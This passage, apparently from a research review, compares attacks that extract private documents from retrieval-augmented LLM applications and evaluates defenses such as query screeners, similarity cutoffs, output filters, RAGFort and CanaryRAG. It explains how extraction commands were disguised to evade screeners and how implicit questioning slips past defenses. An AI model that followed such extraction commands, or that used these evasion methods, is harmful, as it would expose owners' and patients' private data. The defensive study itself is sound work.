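The retrievers also differed. Zhang and colleagues used maximal marginal relevance, which picks documents that match the query but differ from one another, and they required a minimum similarity. DGEA's queries have little in common with any document, and in the KDD benchmark a similarity minimum cut its score by more than half, while CopyBreak's fell by only about 15%. DGEA did just as badly in LeakDojo's plain applications, so the rewriter does not explain its poor results.

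These differences may not explain everything. DGEA also did worse than RAG-Thief in Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used stores of only 100 overlapping chunks. LeakDojo's ranking is more relevant for an attacker who doesn't know the embedding model, which is the usual case with a commercial application.

### What the percentages count

Jiang and colleagues divided the recovered chunks by the size of the store. Zhang and colleagues divide them by the number of chunks that the attacker could have retrieved with its queries. The 64.4% for DeepSeek-V3 with the Enron store works out as follows:

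0.644 × 5 × 200 = 644 emails

644 / 577,401 ≈ 0.11% of the store

On the medical store, the same attack and model scored only 39.2%, or 392 documents. The attacker therefore obtained 10.8% of the store's 3,633 documents, about a hundred times the share obtained in the higher-scoring test.

On LeakDojo's scale, the roughly 61 medical chunks that RAG-Thief recovered in the revised paper's untargeted tests would score 61 / (3 × 200), or about 10%. Even a perfect copy of that 100-chunk store would score 17%. The fall from 61% in one study to 39% in another therefore doesn't mean that RAG-Thief has become less effective.

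LeakDojo's scale also favors attacks on large stores, where two unrelated queries seldom retrieve the same document. On the Enron emails, Zeng and colleagues' non-adaptive queries reached 83–87% coverage, higher than RAG-Thief's on any model. RAG-Thief continues known emails, which keeps its search among similar ones, a disadvantage when more than half a million others are available.

### SECRET and ALDEN

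In two other studies, researchers used RAG-Thief as a baseline for their own new attacks, so they had little reason to tune it. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of the knowledge base recovered, as Jiang and colleagues do. The paper's own attack, SECRET, uses a language model to revise the command until the application follows it. It then alternates between sending random text and altered versions of leaked documents.

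They sampled 1,000 medical dialogues, retrieved ten per query and allowed 300 queries. Without added defenses, the results were:

| Application model | RAG-Thief | SECRET |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 48.7% |

As in LeakDojo, RAG-Thief's results depended heavily on the application model, and DeepSeek-V3 leaked the most. SECRET's lead on that model was only four points, so most of its advantage on the other models probably came from the extraction command. By default, He and colleagues paired the older attacks with their own basic command because the attacks' original commands worked badly in their setup, so the RAG-Thief column mainly tests RAG-Thief's queries.

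It isn't clear how Claude resisted. According to He and colleagues, it refused nearly all queries from the earlier attacks, but their table lists a refusal rate of 0% for RAG-Thief. Claude may have answered without copying the documents. SECRET's result of 36.5% shows that a different command could still extract them.

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) used older models and counted the distinct chunks each attack extracted. Its own attack, also called ALDEN, uses keywords in the leaked text to estimate which topics the store contains, then steers later queries toward topics it has visited less. In untargeted attacks of 250 queries on a medical store, RAG-Thief obtained 220 distinct chunks from Llama 2, 326 from Qwen2-72B and 378 from ChatGPT-4. Another attack, Pirate, obtained 419–475, and ALDEN obtained 594–688.

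The ranking matches Di Maio and colleagues' results, but the counts are hard to interpret. With three chunks per query, 250 queries can retrieve at most 750 chunks, yet Lyu and colleagues list up to 1,714 leaked chunks for ALDEN, including repeats. They may have counted smaller pieces of text. For RAG-Thief, the totals with and without repeats are identical, most likely because the program had discarded duplicates before the count.

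## Defenses and how well they work

Jiang and colleagues proposed one defense for each stage of a RAG application: screening incoming queries for malicious commands, retrieving only chunks that meet a minimum similarity to the query, and comparing the model's answers with the stored text. They tested the last two against their own attack, but not the screening. Other groups have since tested all three, and two groups have built new defenses and tested them against RAG-Thief.

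### Screening the query

A screener checks each query for signs of an extraction command before retrieval. RAG-Thief should be easy to catch this way, because every query it sends tells the model to repeat the retrieved text. Jiang and colleagues expected existing screeners to catch only the cruder commands, and noted that an attacker could switch to a better command.

In their KDD benchmark, Qi and colleagues had a language model check each query, and the application dropped any that the model judged malicious. This stopped most queries from every attack that uses an explicit command, including CopyBreak.

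In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues used a gentler version, in which GPT-4.1 mini removes the suspicious part of a query and passes on the rest. A customer whose question it wrongly flags may therefore still get an answer. On the financial store with DeepSeek-V3, this cut RAG-Thief's leakage from 30.3% of the possible maximum to 2.0%, or from about 303 documents to 20. Leakage from the other five attacks fell below 1%.

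The choice of screener made a large difference. Prompt-Guard-2, a small model that detects prompt injections, reduced RAG-Thief's leakage to 1.2%. Llama-Guard-3, a much larger model for content moderation, left it at 30.8%, probably because a request to repeat some text isn't harmful in itself.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote two new commands that present the copying as a routine task. With these, RAG-Thief leaked 11.5% and 23.1% despite the GPT-4.1 mini screener, and one of the other attacks leaked 59.6%. For the RAG-Thief command that leaked 11.5%, the screener still cut leakage by about three-quarters compared with Llama-Guard, which allowed 44.2% and was close to no defense.

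Neither benchmark measured how many ordinary questions its screener rejected or altered. The known cost is an extra model call for every query.

### Questions that look ordinary

An attacker can also leave out the command. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack), which asks questions that a normal customer might ask. IKEA has a language model list concepts related to the application's subject, then turns one into a question. It becomes less likely to choose concepts similar to those that led to refusals or irrelevant answers. After a useful answer, it picks a new concept that is far from the last question but close to the answer. It goes back to its list when the answers start to repeat.

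Wang and colleagues tested IKEA against intent screening, keyword filtering and protective instructions combined, and against a filter that blocks answers resembling the stored text. They report that IKEA extracted over 91% of the chunks, with a 96% success rate, while evading such defenses. The extracted chunks can't be copies of the stored text, because IKEA never asks for the original wording and the filter would block a close copy.

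Qi and colleagues found that IKEA was the only attack their query screener failed to stop, but its answers mostly paraphrased the retrieved text. On a Vietnamese medical store, IKEA's answers scored 1.98 out of 100 for overlap in wording with that text, compared with 98.99 for DGEA. On a Chinese medical store, the scores were 0.23 and 53.35.

LeakDojo appears to contradict this, since its screener cut IKEA's leakage from 13.6% to 0.3%. However, Zhang and colleagues had added an explicit copying command to IKEA so they could score it like the other attacks, and the screener could detect that command.

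Screening can therefore protect a document's wording much better than the knowledge in it. That may be enough for an owner mainly worried about verbatim leaks of patient records or copyrighted text. It helps less for an owner worried about competitors. Wang and colleagues used answers obtained with IKEA to build a substitute application that performed almost as well as the original on multiple-choice and open questions.

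### A minimum similarity for retrieval

With a minimum similarity, the retriever returns only chunks that score above a cutoff, so a random or unnatural query may retrieve nothing.

Jiang and colleagues tested cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 on the Harry Potter store, with GPT-4 generating the answers. Higher cutoffs substantially reduced the number of chunks recovered. The researchers say the attack still works at the cutoffs owners usually set, because its continuations resemble the stored text, and they warn that a strict cutoff can make the application less helpful.

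The KDD benchmark supports both of their points. The table gives the share of retrieved chunks that were new to the attacker, averaged over four datasets.

| Attack | No defense | With a minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The rise in IKEA's score doesn't necessarily mean the cutoff helped it, because a cutoff reduces the total number of chunks retrieved as well as the number of new ones. For the same reason, the number of chunks CopyBreak obtained may have fallen by more than its score suggests.

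In a separate test, a cutoff of 0.3 hardly affected CopyBreak, while 0.5 or 0.7 reduced the success of nearly every attack to almost zero. But raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 also made the application much worse at finding the documents that ordinary questions needed.

Owners can't copy these numbers, because different embedding models produce different ranges of similarity scores. LeakDojo's retriever required a similarity of at least 0.75, and RAG-Thief still retrieved up to 74.8% of the possible maximum. Owners have to set the cutoff by testing real customer questions on their own systems.

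### Protective instructions and forced summaries

The defenses described so far try to keep private text away from the model. An owner can instead let the model read the text but restrict what it writes. The simplest way is to instruct the model in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) not to reveal raw or private passages. In the KDD benchmark, this reduced both copying and the rate of successful queries for most attacks, with IKEA again the exception.

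Qi and colleagues also tried telling the model to summarize the retrieved documents, keeping only what the question required. This reduced copying in every attack. On the Vietnamese store, DGEA's overlap in wording fell from 98.99 to 12.88. Summarizing also helps against random queries because the model has nothing to summarize if nothing in the documents is relevant to the question.

Summarizing retrieved documents can make ordinary answers worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a separate summarizer that extracts the relevant parts of each document before the answering model sees them. They used a language model to judge faithfulness, meaning how well an answer's claims agree with the retrieved text. With Gemma-3-27B on the scientific store, leakage fell from 20.2% to 0.9%, but faithfulness fell from 86.4 to 41.4 out of 100. On the financial store, faithfulness fell less, from 89.6 to 78.5,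 while leakage fell from 39.2% to 8.5%. More generally, they found that applications with more faithful answers tended to leak more.

An owner can also rewrite the documents in advance, so that the application never handles the originals. Qi and colleagues tested one such method, SAGE, on the Harry Potter and Pokémon stores, and it reduced the similarity between answers and source text more than summaries or system prompts did. They estimated that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would take more than ten days and cost about $6,100. They consider this impractical for large stores, though the price seems small compared with the cost of building a valuable knowledge base. Keeping the rewritten documents current and accurate may be the bigger problem.

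### Comparing the answer with the stored text

An application can check a finished answer against the knowledge base, remove any matching passages and generate the answer again. Jiang and colleagues tested this defense, using exact text matching, against a targeted attack on the Harry Potter store. Recovery fell from 81% to 80% with Qwen2-72B and from 80% to 79% with GLM-4-Plus, a drop of one chunk out of 100 in each case.

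Exact matching fails if the copy differs even slightly from the original. Models introduce such differences by accident, as when GPT-4 corrected spelling and punctuation in text from the medical store, and an attacker can cause them deliberately.

Zhang and colleagues used a looser filter that blocks an answer if its word sequence is similar enough to the retrieved text. When they added it to the query screener, RAG-Thief's leakage fell from 11.5% to 3.2% with one disguised command and from 23.1% to 9.0% with the other. The other attacks still leaked between 5% and 30%.

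Part of the remaining leakage may come from how the filter calculates similarity. Its score also depends on the rest of the answer, whereas LeakDojo counts a leak whenever more than half of a document appears. An answer can therefore leak a document and still pass the filter. A filter that measured how much of each document appears in the answer would catch these leaks.

When the attacks used their original commands, the screener and filter together reduced leakage to almost nothing in most tests. RAG-Thief did best on DeepSeek-V3, where leakage from one store still reached 10.0%, though the leaked answers contained almost no unbroken copies of 50 tokens or more.

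### RAGFort: separating topics and constraining the output

*RAGFort* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines a change to the index with a change to how the model writes. It uses both because an attack can extract more from one topic or spread from one topic to the next, and blocking only one of these routes leaves the other open.

To make it harder for an attack to spread between topics, RAGFort automatically groups the chunks by topic. It then trains a new embedding model to place chunks close together if they share a topic and far apart if they don't, and rebuilds the index with it. A query about one topic is then less likely to retrieve chunks from another.

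To limit how much leaks within a topic, two models share the writing. A draft model proposes each token, and a reference model, usually larger, takes over when:

max *q* < max *p* − *α* · *D*(*p*, *q*) + *η* · *q*(*z*) / *p*(*z*)

Here *q* and *p* are the probabilities that the draft and reference models assign to the possible next tokens, so max *q* and max *p* measure each model's confidence. *D* measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, *z* is the private chunk, and *α* and *η* are weights. The last term is large when the draft model is more likely than the reference model to reproduce the chunk, which makes a switch more likely. The rule can provide only limited protection if the reference model is just as likely to repeat the text.

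Li and colleagues tested RAGFort with three application models on stores of 2,500 medical chunks, 2,000 emails and 320 math problems. They started RAG-Thief with between 50 and 300 prepared prompts, depending on the store. Its recovery rates were:

| Store | No defense | RAGFort |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 51.6–59.9% | 26.7–29.4% |
| Email | 47.9–54.2% | 17.7–24.6% |
| Math | 67.8–70.3% | 37.8–38.4% |

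The two parts work better together. On the medical store with Qwen-14B, the new index alone reduced recovery from 57.2% to 41.2%, the constrained writing alone to 51.3%, and both to 28.0%.

Ordinary users lose little accuracy. Li and colleagues put the drop at less than 2 percentage points, although their results include a 2.5-point drop for Qwen-14B on the math problems. The owner has to retrain the embedding model, rebuild the index and change how the model generates text, which may not be possible with a model from a commercial provider.

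RAGFort roughly halves what RAG-Thief recovers, but losing over a quarter of a medical knowledge base to an attacker is still serious damage. Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the defense and adapted to it.

### CanaryRAG: planting markers in the retrieved text

In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present CanaryRAG, a defense that tries to detect copying as it happens. It borrows an idea from software security, where a program can place a known value, called a canary, next to sensitive data in memory and stop if something overwrites it.

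CanaryRAG inserts meaningless marker strings into the retrieved chunks just before the model reads them. A normal answer should not contain a marker, but a model that copies a chunk will usually copy the marker too. The application holds back each stretch of output until it has checked it for markers, and stops the answer if it finds one.

An attacker who knows about the markers may try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs the model a second time in parallel, with the user's query wrapped in an instruction to output the markers. The user never sees this second answer. If it contains too few markers, the query is probably suppressing them, and the application treats it as an attack.

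Xie and colleagues tested three chatbots with 500 chunks each and allowed up to 1,500 attack attempts. They assumed that the attacker knew the subject and started with ten prompts about it. They also retested RAGFort and two simpler defenses. RAG-Thief's recovery rates were:

| Store | No defense | Reranking | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% |
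| Encyclopedia | 49.6% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical | 63.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% |

Reranking barely reduced leakage, as in LeakDojo. Summarization ranged from nearly useless on the medical store to almost as effective as CanaryRAG on the encyclopedia. RAGFort removed between a quarter and a half of the leakage, somewhat less than in its designers' tests. CanaryRAG did best on every store, though these results come from its own designers.

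On the medical chatbot, CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary attacks. Against attackers who knew about the defense, it detected 94.1% of attacks using one combination of evasion techniques and 95.6% using another. Without the second run of the model, those rates fell to 51.8% and 23.4%, so that run provides much of the protection against informed attackers. The reported results for these evasive attacks include only detection rates, not how much text the attackers extracted.

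How well a 94.1% detection rate protects a knowledge base depends on what the owner does after an alarm. If the application only blocks the answer, about 12 of 200 evasive queries would get through. Closing the account at the first alarm would stop most attackers on their first query.

Closing accounts that quickly would also affect honest customers. CanaryRAG raised a false alarm on at most 0.15% of ordinary queries, which is very low for a single question. But if false alarms occur independently, a customer who asked 500 questions would have about an even chance of triggering at least one:

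1 − 0.9985⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 53%

An owner would do better to wait for several alarms from the same account.

The other drawbacks are modest. Answer quality barely changed, and response times stayed close to normal because the two runs happen at the same time. The second run raises total computing to 1.9 times the undefended level. Xie and colleagues measured 3.25 times for RAGFort, whereas Li and colleagues found that RAGFort left computing about the same or reduced it. The savings in Li and colleagues' tests came from replacing a large model with a smaller draft model, and Xie and colleagues' chatbots already ran on small models.

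CanaryRAG detects copying, so it offers little protection against someone who collects knowledge through ordinary questions. Xie and colleagues left the IKEA attack out of their tests because it doesn't reconstruct the original text. CanaryRAG suits applications that rarely need to quote their documents at length.

### Access control and query limits

None of these studies tested access control or query limits against RAG-Thief, so the argument for these defenses is based on how retrieval works.

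Access control limits the retriever to documents that the user has permission to read. A chunk it never retrieves can't leak, whatever command the attacker uses. This makes sense for a company assistant whose users have different permissions, but it doesn't help much with a public application that answers every customer from the same store.

A query limit restricts how much an attacker can extract, because each query can leak at most the *k* chunks it retrieves. On LeakDojo's medical store of 3,633 documents, with five retrieved per query, 100 queries could leak no more than 14% of them. The same limit would do little to protect stores as small as Jiang and colleagues'.

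In Zhang and colleagues' longest test, Pirate's coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. A limit of 100 queries a day would spread those 6,000 queries over two months. That would give the owner time to notice the attack, but only if someone is monitoring the traffic and the attacker can't open more accounts.

Xie and colleagues advise owners not to use RAG at all for the most sensitive material, such as proprietary chemical processes and trade-secret algorithms, because an application has to reveal some of its knowledge base to be useful.
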